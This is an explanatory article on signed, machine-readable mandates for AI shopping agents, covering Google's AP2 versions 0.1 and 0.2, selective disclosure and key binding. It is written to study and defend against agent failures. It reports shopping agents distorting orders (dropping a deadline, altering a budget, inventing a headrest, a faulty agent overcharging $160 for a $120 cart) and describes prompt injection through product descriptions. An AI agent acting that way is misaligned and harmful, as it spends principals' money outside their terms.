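# Signed machine-readable mandates in AI purchasing chains: what they fix and what stays ambiguous

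## How orders get distorted between agents, and what a signed mandate is

A signed mandate is a structured record of what a software agent may buy, for whom and within what limits. Its digital signature lets anyone who receives it detect later changes. Several groups have proposed such records for purchases by AI agents, and the best-known proposal is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from 2025. An order from the principal, the person or organisation the agents buy for, may pass through several agents before it reaches a shop. At each handoff from one agent to the next, the sending agent often restates the order in its own words, so the order can end up different from what the principal wanted.

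### An order for a chair

In an invented example, a woman tells her assistant that she wants an office chair for her bad back, under $300 in total, delivered by Friday, and in grey if possible. The assistant asks a shopping agent for a grey ergonomic chair with a headrest, priced up to $300, by Friday. The shopping agent asks a merchant's agent for grey ergonomic chairs with headrests up to $300. The merchant's agent offers one at $289 plus $34 for delivery, arriving the following Wednesday, and the shopping agent buys it.

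| What the woman said | What the shopping agent received | What the merchant's agent received | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered by Friday | By Friday | Nothing | A limit dropped |
| Under $300 in total | Priced up to $300 | Up to $300 | A limit altered |
| Grey if possible | Grey | Grey | A preference turned into a requirement |
| Nothing | With a headrest | With a headrest | A detail invented |

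She pays $323 for a chair that comes five days late. None of the messages looks odd on its own, and the headrest may be a sensible guess. The agents loosened the order by dropping the Friday deadline and the words "in total", so the purchase broke her terms and she will notice. They also narrowed it by requiring grey and a headrest, which is harder for her to spot. The same shop might have had a black chair for $260, delivery included, arriving on Thursday, and she would never have heard of it.

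On an ordinary shopping site, she would have set a price filter and picked a delivery date herself. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the online identity standards body the OpenID Foundation, describes such clicks and form entries as a clear, auditable grant of intent. An agent has to work out the grant from free text, a voice command or a forwarded email, so it can misread her intent before a second agent is involved.

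### What experiments have measured

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that closely parallels what happened to the Friday deadline. It used synthetic office tasks in which one unmet condition blocked an action. For example, a summary for a vendor must not leave the company until a security review approves it. One model call read the full record and identified the condition, a second wrote the handoff, and a third chose what to do after seeing the handoff but not the full policy behind it. In all 1,296 episodes, across six model configurations, the first call identified the condition correctly, so the losses occurred after that step.

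When the handoff stated the condition directly, by giving a stop status, the missing prerequisite, the person able to grant it and a permitted alternative, every condition survived and the last agent never took the forbidden action. After several rounds of summarising, 97.2% of handoffs had weakened or lost the condition, and the last agent took the forbidden action in 31.9% of episodes. Rewrites that left the missing approval for the next agent to sort out weakened or lost the condition less often (76.7% of handoffs), but the forbidden action followed more often (60.8% of episodes). Often the handoff still mentioned the approval but described it as a formality, much as "by Friday" might become "Friday would be good".

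Those rates are high partly because the experimenters chose rewrites likely to weaken a condition, used a single model call to simulate the whole run of summaries, and told the last agent to treat the handoff as authoritative. The 97.2% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often ordinary shopping agents fail. The comparison with direct handoffs is more useful, and a repair test supports it. Sun and colleagues took 64 damaged handoffs, restored the four fields and ran each through two different executors. Recognition of the condition rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero.

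*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested how much information is lost when every agent simply tries to copy a message. It used short work briefs of twelve facts each, including quantities, deadlines and prohibitions. Each brief was rewritten six times, in formats ranging from free prose to JSON, which stores data as named fields. After the sixth rewrite, a strong model had kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format, while a small model with 1.5 billion parameters had kept between 61.2% and 81.7%. The score treats missing and changed facts alike, so it covers both a dropped deadline and an altered budget.

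This result is good news for chains of capable models, but Zeng told every model to pass on the complete brief, and attributes the worse decay in earlier work to chains whose stages transform their material. For instance, *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found that repeated translation often distorted texts more as the chain grew longer. Shopping agents also have to transform an order, turning a buyer's request into a search and then a choice among offers. Their losses probably fall between those of Zeng's strong model and those of the worst rewrites in the office tasks, but neither experiment involved buying anything.

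*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested how invented details affect delegated searches. It gave a model lists of book titles and had it send search agents to find the release years. The delegating model often added details that the request did not contain, such as whether a title was a book or a film. For books published after its training data ended, only 4% to 6% of the medium labels that GPT-5 added were right. When asked about a 2026 novel, *The Night We Met*, it sent an agent to look up a song of the same name, and the agent returned the song's release year, 2015. On these recent books, GPT-5 scored 91% when it searched for itself and 52% to 60% when it worked through other agents. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but any assistant that delegates a request for a product launched after its training could make the same mistake.

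There is less evidence of preferences turning into requirements. In *CAVEAT* (2026), shopping agents received requests with two equally weighted preferences, such as a light laptop and a long battery life. In 45 of 50 runs, the agent bought whichever product it had inspected that best met the first-named preference. When the order of the preferences was reversed, it did so in 41 of 50. The agents treated word order as a ranking that the user never gave, which is similar to changing "grey if possible" to "grey", but not quite the same error.

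Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for invented rules in the summaries that agents write to continue their own work, with no attacker involved. Two small open models stated a restriction unsupported by the record in 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries, and a nonexistent permission in 0.1% and 1.3%. One summary treated an approval as valid although the approver had withdrawn it two steps later. The true rates could be higher because readers checked only the summaries that an automatic filter had flagged. Still, the results suggest that unprovoked inventions are uncommon per handoff, though they matter because agents make so many handoffs.

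Part of the remedy is to let each agent write its message from the full record instead of from the previous message alone. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had chains of eight agents learn the hidden rules of small game worlds, with each agent leaving a 300-character note for the next. The notes lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from keeping its full history. In the worlds where the loss was largest, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of it when their writers could consult the full record of earlier play, so most of that loss came from summarising summaries.

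In the chair example, this is a reason to send the woman's terms unchanged alongside the agents' own messages. The merchant's agent then needs a way to check that the terms it receives are the ones she set, since they arrive through two agents it has no reason to trust.

### Hashes, signatures and credentials

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a digest. The same text always gives the same digest, and changing one character gives a completely different one. For SHA-256, a widely used hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct two different texts with the same digest. Comparing digests therefore shows whether two copies of a text match.

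A digital signature adds a link to a particular signer. The signer has a private key, which is kept secret, and a mathematically related public key, which is shared. Software computes the record's digest and signs it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the record. If the shopping agent changes 300 to 330, the check fails, and the agent cannot produce a new valid signature without the private key. The agent can still omit the signed record and send its own summary, so signing helps only if the merchant or the payment company asks for the record and compares the purchase with it.

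A verifiable credential is a signed set of claims in a standard form. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), a World Wide Web Consortium standard, defines the roles: an issuer makes the claims, a holder keeps the credential and a verifier checks it. For example, a university issues a degree certificate, the graduate holds it and an employer verifies it. A mandate can follow the same pattern. The woman, or a company that others trust to obtain her approval, issues the terms, the shopping agent holds them and the merchant verifies them.

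Showing the whole mandate to everyone would be unwise. A merchant who knows that the ceiling is $300 has little reason to offer the chair at $260, while the company that releases the payment does need to see the ceiling. SD-JWT, a format that Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, specify as an internet standard, lets the holder reveal some fields and keep others back without breaking the signature. It works like this:

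1. For each field that the holder may hide, the issuer's software makes a small list of a random string, the field's name and its value, for example `["random string", "max_total", "300 USD"]`. The encoded list is a disclosure.
2. The software hashes the disclosure and puts the digest into the record where the field would have stood. Then it signs the record.
3. The holder sends the signed record together with the disclosures it wants to reveal.
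4. The verifier checks the signature, hashes each disclosure and confirms that the digest appears in the record.

The random string, or salt, prevents guessing. Without it, a merchant could hash every whole-dollar budget from $1 to $1,000 and see which digest matched. The standard recommends 128 bits of randomness for each salt, which makes that search infeasible.

Selective disclosure, which lets a mandate's holder hide some fields, can undermine purchase limits because a verifier cannot check a value it never receives. If the holder may hide the Friday deadline, an agent can present the mandate without it and the signature will still pass. The issuer decides which fields the holder can hide, so the mandate's designer has to keep the deadline visible or ensure that the merchant's software rejects any mandate that does not reveal it.

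A signed mandate can still be copied, and a thief who obtained the chair mandate could try to spend against it. Key binding stops a thief from using the copy. The issuer includes the shopping agent's public key in the signed mandate, and to use the mandate, the agent must sign a second, short token with the matching private key. According to Fett and colleagues, the token must contain a hash of the mandate and its revealed fields, the time, the name of the intended recipient and a nonce, a value that ties the signature to this one transaction. A thief can't sign the token without the private key, and a merchant can't reuse the agent's token at another shop because it names a different recipient. Key binding is optional in the standard, and each verifier sets its own policy on whether to require it. It proves only that the agent controls the key, so an agent that has misread the order can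 still produce a valid signature.

### Integrity, authorisation and fidelity

Suppose the woman's assistant turns her request into a mandate before contacting anyone. The draft has four fields: a grey ergonomic office chair, a headrest, a maximum price of $300, and delivery by Friday. Her phone displays the fields, she taps "approve", and the phone signs the mandate. This signed record raises three separate questions.

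Integrity means that nobody has altered the record since it was signed, and a valid signature shows this. If the shopping agent leaves the Friday deadline out of its message, the merchant's software can still read it in the mandate and refuse a Wednesday delivery as too late. Editing the date would make the signature invalid.

Authorisation means that the principal approved the record. The signature is good evidence that she did, but it proves only that someone used a particular key. Her son may have had the phone, or she may have tapped without reading. South expects people to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents multiply, and warns that they will approve by reflex. It also matters who holds the key. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the agent drafts the content and the user approves it on a trusted surface, a screen that no language model runs, but the company behind the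 agent may hold the signing key. The merchant then has to trust that the company asked her.

Fidelity is whether the record matches what the principal meant, and the signature doesn't help with it. She meant $300 including delivery, but the mandate limits only the price before delivery. If the merchant can now deliver on Friday for the same $34, the purchase passes every check and she pays $323. The colour and the headrest have also become signed requirements. No verifier will object to them, because a grey chair with a headrest is within all her limits, and she still won't see the $260 black chair. Signing preserved her deadline, which the shopping agent would later have dropped, but it also preserved the three mistakes the assistant had already made.

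Zeng's experiment shows the same effect without any cryptography. Halfway along chains of the small model, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one, and in the JSON format the wrong name survived to the end in 97% of chains. The JSON format also changed where facts were lost. The small model had 80% of the facts right after its first conversion into JSON, then lost 4.7 points over the next five rewrites. Most of the errors came from that first conversion of prose into fields, which a mandate also requires. With a mandate, however, the conversion happens only once, on a screen where the woman has a chance to catch errors.

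Sporny and colleagues similarly say that verifying a credential does not imply that its claims are true. An employer who doubts a degree certificate can call the university, but only the woman can say what she meant. She could easily correct "price" to "total" if she noticed it. Her bad back is harder to specify. In the draft it became "ergonomic", a word that sellers attach to many chairs. A better draft might ask for adjustable lumbar support and a certain seat depth, which software could check against a product listing, but she may not know which of them her back needs until she has sat in the chair for a week.

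## Google's first version: the 2025 intent, cart and payment mandates

Google released version 0.1 of its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on 16 September 2025 (Weiss, 2025, *Google releases AI payments protocol that includes support for stablecoins*). Version 0.2 replaced it on 28 April 2026 (PPC Land, *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*) and has two types of mandate (AP2, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*), where the first version had three. With the new release, Google also gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards (Google, *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The first version put most of a buyer's request into one piece of prose for her to sign, so it is a good test of what a signature can do when software has few limits to check.

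### The problems Google named

Online payment systems assume that a person is looking at the shop's page and pressing the buy button herself. AP2's specification lists four questions that arise when an agent presses it instead. What proves that the user authorised this purchase? How can a merchant know that the agent's request reflects what she wants? What protects people when the agent misunderstands her or invents product details? Who is accountable when a purchase goes wrong?

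Google answered with a principle it called "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", which is still in AP2's current documentation. Under this principle, a transaction should rest on "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent" and not only on an interpretation of a language model's output. Proof is deterministic if the same check on the same record always gives the same result, and non-repudiable if the signer cannot credibly deny having signed.

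According to the specification, this directly addresses misinterpretation by agents. But a signature can't correct a misreading that came before it, and in version 0.1 a second model might then have to interpret the signed mandate.

### Who wrote, signed and received each mandate

| Mandate | Who wrote it | Who signed it | Main contents | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The shopping agent | The user, if she would be absent at the purchase | The request in prose, optional limits on seller, product and refunds, and an expiry time | The merchant |
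| Cart | The merchant | The merchant first, then the user | The exact items, the total and the accepted payment methods | The user for approval, then the merchant as evidence |
| Payment | The shopping agent | The user | The amount, the chosen payment method and the merchant's agent | The user's wallet provider, the merchant and its payment processor, and possibly the card network and bank |

The payment mandate was separate because a bank needs different information than a shop does. Under AP2's specification, the bank or card network always had to learn that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. It did not need to see what was in the cart, although its rules could require more detail with the user's consent. In a dispute, the merchant could hand over the full cart or intent mandate. The specification also included a non-binding table of the evidence for common failures.

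The user signed the cart only indirectly. The cart mandate had a field for the merchant's signature but none for the user's, as AdijeShen pointed out in *Security Inconsistencies Between Specification and Implementation in Mandate Design*, a bug report on the project's public code. The user instead signed the payment mandate, and that signature was meant to cover a digest of the cart. This can work as well as a direct signature, but Google's sample code did not yet generate the user's signature. It joined the digests of the cart and the payment with an underscore and stored the result where the signature belonged.

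A signature over both documents also doesn't show that they match. *AP2 Human-Present*, another bug report, describes a faulty shopping agent that writes a payment mandate for $160 when the merchant's cart lists a jacket at $120. If the user missed the difference and approved both, the sample software could charge her $160. The specification said the two mandates were bound together, but it did not clearly state which fields had to match or which company had to compare them and refuse the payment.

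### A purchase with the user present

Suppose the woman who wants an office chair stays at her phone until the purchase is complete. The specification's sequence would run like this:

1. The shopping agent turns her request into an intent mandate and shows it to her. She confirms it.
2. She gives her address. The agent asks her credentials provider, the company that runs her digital wallet, which payment methods she has.
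3. The agent sends the intent mandate to the merchant's agent, which prepares a cart. The merchant's own system, not its AI agent, signs the cart and so commits the shop to supplying those goods at that price.
4. The agent shows her the cart and she picks a card. The wallet provider issues a token, a stand-in for the card number, so the agent never handles the number itself.
5. The agent writes the payment mandate and sends her to a trusted surface, which displays it with the cart. She confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, and her device records her approval.
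6. The agent passes the payment mandate to the wallet provider and the merchant. The merchant's payment processor uses it to obtain the payment credentials and charges the card.

The specification calls the fifth step "load bearing", and the design does depend on her reading the screen. The cart makes her check easier because it shows a real offer, and she can see that $323 is more than $300. With a draft mandate, she would have to notice that "price" should have been "total". AP2's message format supported this check by forbidding the merchant's agent to produce a cart until it had everything that affects the price, including the delivery address if delivery costs depended on it.

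She could still fail to notice the Wednesday delivery, because none of the published sample carts shows a delivery date. The cart also would not show her the $260 black chair, which the merchant's agent had no reason to offer after reading a request for a grey one. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a security study of the protocol, likewise notes that the chain of signatures does not prevent errors or manipulation in the reasoning that precedes it.

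### A purchase with the user absent

Some orders have to wait for an event, such as a price falling below $100 or concert tickets going on sale. The user may be asleep when it happens and unable to approve a cart. In AP2's *Life of a Transaction*, she approves "the agent's understanding of their intent" in advance. The agent shows her its interpretation of her request, and she signs the intent mandate by authenticating herself, for instance with a fingerprint. The agent later shows this mandate to a merchant. If the merchant decides it can fill the order, the purchase goes through without further approval from her.

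The user-absent flow was at first more a plan than a working feature. AP2's roadmap listed only user-present purchases for version 0.1 and left user-absent ones to later releases, and the technical part of the specification covered only user-present purchases. Version 0.2 introduced payments without the user present. Some of the gaps in the first intent mandate were therefore unfinished work rather than flaws in a system already spending people's money in their absence.

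### Inside the intent mandate

Under the specification, the intent mandate could hold the identities of payer and payee, the payment methods the agent might charge, product categories or specific product codes, criteria such as refundability, signals for fraud checks, and an expiry time. It could also hold a "Prompt Playback", which the specification defines as "The Agent's understanding of the User's prompt in natural language."

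The published schema, the code that fixed the field names, was much thinner. It had six fields. Here they are with the chair order filled in, on the assumption that the agent paraphrases it well:

| Field | What it held | The chair order |
|---|---|---|
| `natural_language_description` | The request in prose | "Office chair for a bad back, under $300 including delivery, delivered by Friday, grey if possible" |
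| `merchants` | Permitted sellers; empty meant any | Empty |
| `skus` | Permitted product codes; empty meant any | Empty |
| `requires_refundability` | Whether the goods had to be refundable | False |
| `intent_expiry` | When the mandate lapsed | Friday |
| `user_cart_confirmation_required` | Whether the user had to approve the final cart | False |

The first row contains everything the woman asked for. The schema had no field for a maximum price, a quantity, a colour or a delivery date. The expiry time limits when the agent may buy, not when the chair must arrive, so an agent could order the chair on Thursday, before the mandate expires, for delivery the following Wednesday.

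Descriptions of the protocol often suggested more than the published schema offered. *Agents of Commerce*, a news summary of the launch, says that the agent would ask the user for terms such as her top price, size and colour. In *Agent Factory Recap*, Lador (2025), a Google engineer, gives "buy tickets under $200" as an intent that a user might sign. The mandate could include such limits, but only as words in its description. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) is closer to the schema when it describes the mandate as a signed free-form goal, such as an order for a certain running shoe in men's size 10.

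In the user-absent flow, the user would sign a paraphrase of her request. Her signature would keep terms such as "by Friday" and "including delivery" intact on the way to the merchant. Prose can also hold anything she cares about, such as the "if possible" after "grey", even if the designers of a fixed form wouldn't have thought to include it.

A merchant can't check a sentence as simply as a number. In version 0.1, the merchant or its agent decided whether a given chair was suitable for a bad back, and it earned money if the answer was yes. The mandate also had only one text field, with no separate place for the user's original words. If a user asked for a grey chair "if possible" and her agent wrote only "grey", nobody reading the mandate later could see that she was flexible.

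Google's samples show how vague a mandate's text could be. The example in AP2's message format reads "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size" and allows any merchant and any product. The mandate does not give the size, and "cool" is a matter of taste. It also sets `user_cart_confirmation_required` to false, so the agent could buy without asking again. According to *a2a-ap2 0.3.1*, an independent version of the schema written in Rust, this setting must be true if the user has not signed the mandate, but the sample has no signature.

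The same sample calls the refund field `required_refundability`, while Google's code calls it `requires_refundability`. The Rust software ignores field names it does not recognise, so it would accept the sample mandate and drop the demand for refundable shoes without reporting an error. Structured fields prevent rewording only when every program uses the same field names and rejects mandates containing names it does not recognise.

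In one demonstration, Google instructed its sample shopping agent never to include the user's price guidance in the mandate. ArthurChiao's *An Illustrated Guide to AP2 (Agent Payment Protocol) (2025)* reproduces the instructions, under which the agent uses the budget privately to filter the offers it receives. The instructions don't give a reason, but it is probably to keep the merchant from learning the user's price limit by reading the mandate. In the logged run, the mandate's description was "espresso coffee maker", and the merchant's agent returned carts at $89.99, $249 and $599.99. This is harmless when the user picks a machine herself, but if she had been away, all three would have matched the mandate equally well, and staying within her budget would have depended on the agent remembering it.

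As AdijeShen reported, the schema also had no field for the user's signature, although the specification promised a signed intent mandate. A shopping agent could therefore have changed the description after the user confirmed it, and the merchant would have had no way to tell. The payment mandate also had no field that pointed back to the intent mandate, so a bank could not have confirmed that an absent user had agreed to anything in advance. In March 2026, about six weeks before version 0.2 appeared, the contributor ayushozha (2026) proposed both fields in *add user_authorization to IntentMandate and intent binding to PaymentMandate*.

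### Calling the user back

Under AP2's specification, a merchant that doubted whether it could meet a user's request could require her to come back before the purchase. It could show her a few specific products to choose from, and she would then approve an ordinary cart. Or it could ask her a question, and her answer would go into an updated intent mandate.

In the specification's example, a user wants two tickets to a July concert in Las Vegas, as close to the stage as possible, for up to $1,000. The merchant has three kinds of seat that fit and cannot tell which she wants. It asks for her to be brought in, the agent notifies her, and she picks one. Under the specification, the merchant could instead sell her the cheapest tickets that meet the criteria. Those could easily be the wrong ones, because she asked to be as close to the stage as possible.

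The merchant was to choose between these endings by weighing lost sales against returns and unhappy customers. A shop with free returns has a good reason to ask the user, since it pays for a wrong guess. A seller of non-refundable tickets has less reason. A user who required refundable goods would have given the merchant more reason to check with her. If the merchant does check, popular tickets may sell out before she sees the notification, which is what she delegated the purchase to avoid.

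A merchant asks only about what it finds unclear. If the agent's paraphrase says "grey chair, under $300", the request looks clear, and the merchant can't know that grey was optional or that the $300 had to cover delivery. Bringing the user back to clarify therefore works for visibly vague requests but does little to catch a paraphrase that is clear and wrong.

The user had a similar safeguard. If she left `user_cart_confirmation_required` set to true, the agent had to bring every final cart to her, so she had to be present for the purchase. A bank or wallet provider could also require her to return by issuing a challenge, such as a one-time code. This confirms her identity but doesn't clarify what she asked for.

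### Twenty percent more than which price?

The specification ends with a more ambitious use of the intent mandate. A shopper wants a certain jacket in green, but the shop has run out of that colour. She tells her agent that she wants the green one and would pay "up to 20% more for it". Her agent sends this to the merchant in a signed mandate. The merchant's agent identifies her as a keen buyer and looks for a returned jacket, places a special order or even has one made, then offers it at a higher price.

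But it is unclear which price the 20 percent is added to. Suppose the jacket normally costs $150 and the blue one is on sale for $120. Her limit is $144 if she meant the sale price she was looking at, and $180 if the merchant goes by the normal price. If the merchant raises the normal price to $160 before finding a green jacket, the second limit becomes $192. She may also have meant the total with delivery, or the price at another shop. Each reading fits the words she signed, and the merchant controls most of the prices that could determine her limit.

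In the specification's example, the ambiguity does no lasting harm because the merchant's offer goes back to the user, who signs a cart with an exact price and can refuse to pay $180. In a variant that Lador reports from the protocol's product manager, a shopper wants a sold-out red dress by tomorrow and will pay 30 percent more. If the dress becomes available, the merchant's agent could complete the sale automatically. The merchant's interpretation of "30 percent more" would then determine the price, and the shopper would learn it from the receipt. Her agent could have avoided this by calculating the limit in dollars and asking her to approve it, but version 0.1 had no field for that figure.

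## Google's second version: constraints that software can check

Version 0.2 of AP2, from April 2026, has a field for a maximum amount, so the buyer of the red dress could approve a figure in dollars instead of "30 percent more". It defines no field for the request in prose and instead uses constraints, which are typed limits that each come with a rule for checking them. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the new version, names two main additions: purchases while the user is away, and defences against replay, the reuse of a mandate that has already authorised a purchase.

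### Five roles, and agents as potential attackers

AP2 divides a purchase among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, puts together the basket and makes the purchase.
- The merchant signs the checkout, a record of the items and the total, and verifies that the agent may buy them.
- The credential provider, usually the user's wallet provider, verifies that the agent may use a payment method and releases a token for it.
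- The merchant payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment.
- The trusted surface shows the user a mandate and obtains her consent before anything is final.

One company may hold several or all five of these roles. If the company behind the shopping agent also runs the trusted surface and the wallet, the user depends on that company to interpret her request, show her the result and release her money.

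AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions hidden in text it reads, such as a product description. It therefore treats every language model and every agent as a potential attacker, including the user's own shopping agent. The trusted surface must not use a language model. The merchant, the wallet provider and the processor may use one to communicate, but they must check mandates in deterministic code. A merchant's model can therefore no longer affect whether a purchase passes, as it could in version 0.1, where it could judge the purchase against the user's prose.

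AP2 lets the company behind the agent sign for the user, but then each merchant has to decide which agent companies to trust, and each company has to keep its agent from accessing the signing key. Alternatively, the user's wallet can sign mandates with a credential from an outside issuer that the merchant trusts, such as a bank.

The purchase details shown to the user also have to match what the key signs. In AP2's example of signing with a wallet credential, the screen shows one adult Holland Lop rabbit for "USD 150.00", while the payment mandate contains the amount 15000, in cents. The agent supplies both as separate pieces of data. A wallet that displayed the first without comparing it with the second could show $150 and sign for $1,500. AP2 rules this out in principle by requiring the trusted surface to display the mandate's content, but the example includes no step that compares the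 two. Aviv and colleagues treat accurate display as each deployment's responsibility.

### Checkout and payment mandates, open and closed

The checkout mandate authorises a purchase with a merchant, and the merchant checks it. The linked payment mandate authorises the charge, and the wallet provider, the processor and sometimes the card network check it. Either mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate applies to one specific checkout or payment. An open mandate sets constraints on a purchase the agent has not chosen yet and names the agent key that may use the mandate.

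A user who is present sees the finished checkout and approves two closed mandates, while a user who wants to leave approves two open mandates instead. When the agent later finds a suitable offer, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The verifier checks that the right agent signed and that the purchase meets the user's constraints. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

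Splitting the mandates also limits what each party learns. The price ceiling is in the payment mandate, so a merchant can check a basket without learning how much the user would have paid. Google's earlier demonstration could hide the budget only by leaving it out of the mandate. The list of acceptable products is in the checkout mandate, which the bank doesn't need. The separation is weaker when a merchant processes its own payments, as AP2 allows, because the merchant then receives the open payment mandate, which includes the ceiling.

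### The constraints and their rules

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two types of constraint, and AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight.

| Constraint | Rule |
|---|---|
| `checkout.allowed_merchants` | The merchant must be among the list entries that the agent reveals |
| `checkout.line_items` | The basket must fill every requirement with acceptable products and contain nothing else |
| `payment.amount_range` | The amount must lie between the minimum and the maximum, in the stated currency |
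| `payment.budget` | This payment plus all earlier ones under the mandate must not exceed the total |
| `payment.agent_recurrence` | Enough time must have passed since the last use, and the number of uses must stay within any maximum |
| `payment.allowed_payees` | The payee must be on the list |
| `payment.allowed_payment_instruments` | The card or account must be on the list |
| `payment.allowed_pisps` | The payment initiation provider, a company that starts bank transfers for customers, must be on the list |
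| `payment.execution_date` | The payment date must fall within the stated window |
| `payment.reference` | The purchase must use the open checkout mandate that the user approved along with this payment mandate |

An open payment mandate can also fix a value outright, such as the payee, and the closed mandate must then repeat it unchanged.

For the woman who wanted an office chair, `payment.amount_range` fixes one of the four distortions. The constraint applies to the whole payment, so with a maximum of 30000 cents the wallet provider would refuse to pay $323, however the agents had phrased her budget. There is still no constraint for her Friday deadline. `payment.execution_date` controls when the money moves and, like the expiry time in version 0.1, doesn't affect when the chair arrives. The mandate can reflect colour and back support only through the product identifiers it lists, so her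 agent has to find suitable chairs before she leaves. It could list grey and black ones, but no constraint records that she prefers grey.

Anyone may define a further constraint, for example on delivery dates, by giving it a unique name, a list of fields and a rule for evaluating it. But until merchants adopt the new type, a mandate that includes it will fail, because AP2 requires verifiers to treat any unknown constraint as unmet. Rejecting the mandate is safer than ignoring the unknown part, as the independent software for version 0.1 did when it dropped a misspelled demand for refundable shoes. AP2's rule covers unknown constraints but does not mention unknown fields inside a known one. If an agent writes `max_occurrence` instead of the optional field `max_occurrences`, lenient software could ignore the misspelled field and allow any number of payments.

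A failed check doesn't always end the purchase. If a merchant's software encounters a constraint it doesn't recognize or can't evaluate, it returns the error `unresolved_constraint`, and the agent can bring the user back to approve the finished checkout. Version 0.1 let the merchant choose whether to ask her, but version 0.2 requires the verifier's software to stop. If the purchase clearly breaks a constraint, the software instead returns `invalid_mandate`, which AP2 classes as terminal. A $301 chair would therefore end the attempt even if the woman were willing to pay the extra dollar.

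An agent can't bypass a list of permitted merchants by hiding it, because the check also fails if the agent reveals no entries. The agent can hide the merchants it isn't buying from, so the seller doesn't learn which competitors are on the list.

### A shoe purchase in numbers

AP2's worked example is an order for one pair of gold SuperShoe sneakers in women's size 9, bought while the user is away. It runs as follows:

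1. The shopping agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate permits one merchant, `merchant_1`, and one unit of the product `supershoe_limited_edition_gold_sneaker_womens_9_0`. The payment mandate permits between 0 and 20000 cents, payable to the same merchant.
2. The user approves both on the trusted surface. The company behind the agent signs them with its own key. They name the agent's key and expire after an hour.
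3. The agent asks the merchant for a checkout. The merchant signs one for $199, or 19900 cents.
4. The agent signs a closed payment mandate for 19900 cents and sends it to the wallet provider with the open one. The wallet provider confirms that 19900 is no more than 20000 and that the payee is on the list, then releases a token.
5. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and sends it to the merchant with the open one and the token. The merchant checks the product, the quantity and its own identity against the constraints.
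6. The processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment. The processor and the merchant each return a signed receipt.

The agent signed the payment 13 seconds after the open mandates and the checkout 6 seconds later, according to the timestamps in the example. The payment was a dollar under the limit. The user did not restrict the payment method, so the agent could have used any card in her wallet. It used one ending in 4242.

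The wallet provider never sees the shoes, and the merchant need never see the ceiling. Digests hold the two halves together. Each of these fields contains the digest of another record:

| Where the field is | Field | Digest begins | Record it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed checkout mandate | `checkout_hash` | `NivWhu` | The merchant's signed checkout |
| Closed payment mandate | `transaction_id` | `NivWhu` | The same signed checkout |
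| Closed checkout mandate | `sd_hash` | `FzLoxb` | The open checkout mandate |
| Open payment mandate | `conditional_transaction_id` | `FzLoxb` | The same open checkout mandate |
| Closed payment mandate | `sd_hash` | `uixoHe` | The open payment mandate |

The first two rows tie both closed mandates to one checkout. If the merchant raised the price to $199.50 after the agent signed, the checkout would have a new digest and neither mandate would match it. The agent would have to sign again, even though the new price is still under the ceiling. The other rows tie each closed mandate to its open parent and the two parents to each other. A thief therefore can't take permission to spend $200 on shoes and attach it to an order for headphones.

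`transaction_id` is a digest of the basket and the merchant's signature. To stop a wallet provider from guessing the basket from this digest, AP2 requires the merchant to use a signature method that adds fresh randomness each time, which acts as a salt.

The signed checkout in the example also differs from the readable version printed beside it. The readable version gives the price as 199.0 and mentions standard shipping and 30-day returns. The encoded version, which the merchant signs, gives the price as 19900 and leaves out the shipping and return terms, with only links to a privacy policy and terms of service. This is probably an oversight in the documentation, but if a shop's software made the same mistake, a user who had read about 30-day returns would find no such promise in the signed record.

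### Checking a basket as a flow problem

The line-item rule must handle orders that leave the agent a choice. In AP2's example, the user wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. The rule treats this as a maximum-flow problem, a standard calculation of how much can pass through a network of pipes with limited capacity.

The network has a source, a node for each requirement, a node for each product in the basket, and a sink. A pipe runs from the source to each requirement, with capacity equal to the quantity wanted, and from each product to the sink, with capacity equal to the quantity in the basket. Pipes of unlimited capacity join each requirement to the products that satisfy it.

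In symbols, let q<sub>i</sub> be the quantity that requirement i calls for, c<sub>j</sub> the number of units of product j in the basket, and f<sub>ij</sub> the number of those units assigned to requirement i. Only acceptable products may have f<sub>ij</sub> above zero. The software makes the total of all f<sub>ij</sub> as large as possible while keeping

- Σ<sub>j</sub> f<sub>ij</sub> ≤ q<sub>i</sub> for every requirement, and
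- Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>ij</sub> ≤ c<sub>j</sub> for every product.

The basket passes if that largest total equals both Σ q<sub>i</sub>, the number of items wanted, and Σ c<sub>j</sub>, the number in the basket. The order for shoes and socks calls for two items:

| Basket | Items in basket | Largest flow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red shoes, socks | 2 | 2 | Passes |
| Blue shoes, socks | 2 | 2 | Passes |
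| Red shoes, blue shoes | 2 | 1 | Fails: nothing fills the sock requirement |
| Red shoes | 1 | 1 | Fails: the socks are missing |
| Red shoes, blue shoes, socks | 3 | 2 | Fails: one pair of shoes is left over |

The last basket contains everything the user asked for plus an extra pair, and a simple checklist would accept it. The flow rule rejects it because the basket has three items and only two units can flow. The rule would also reject a basket with a free pair of laces if the merchant listed them as a separate item.

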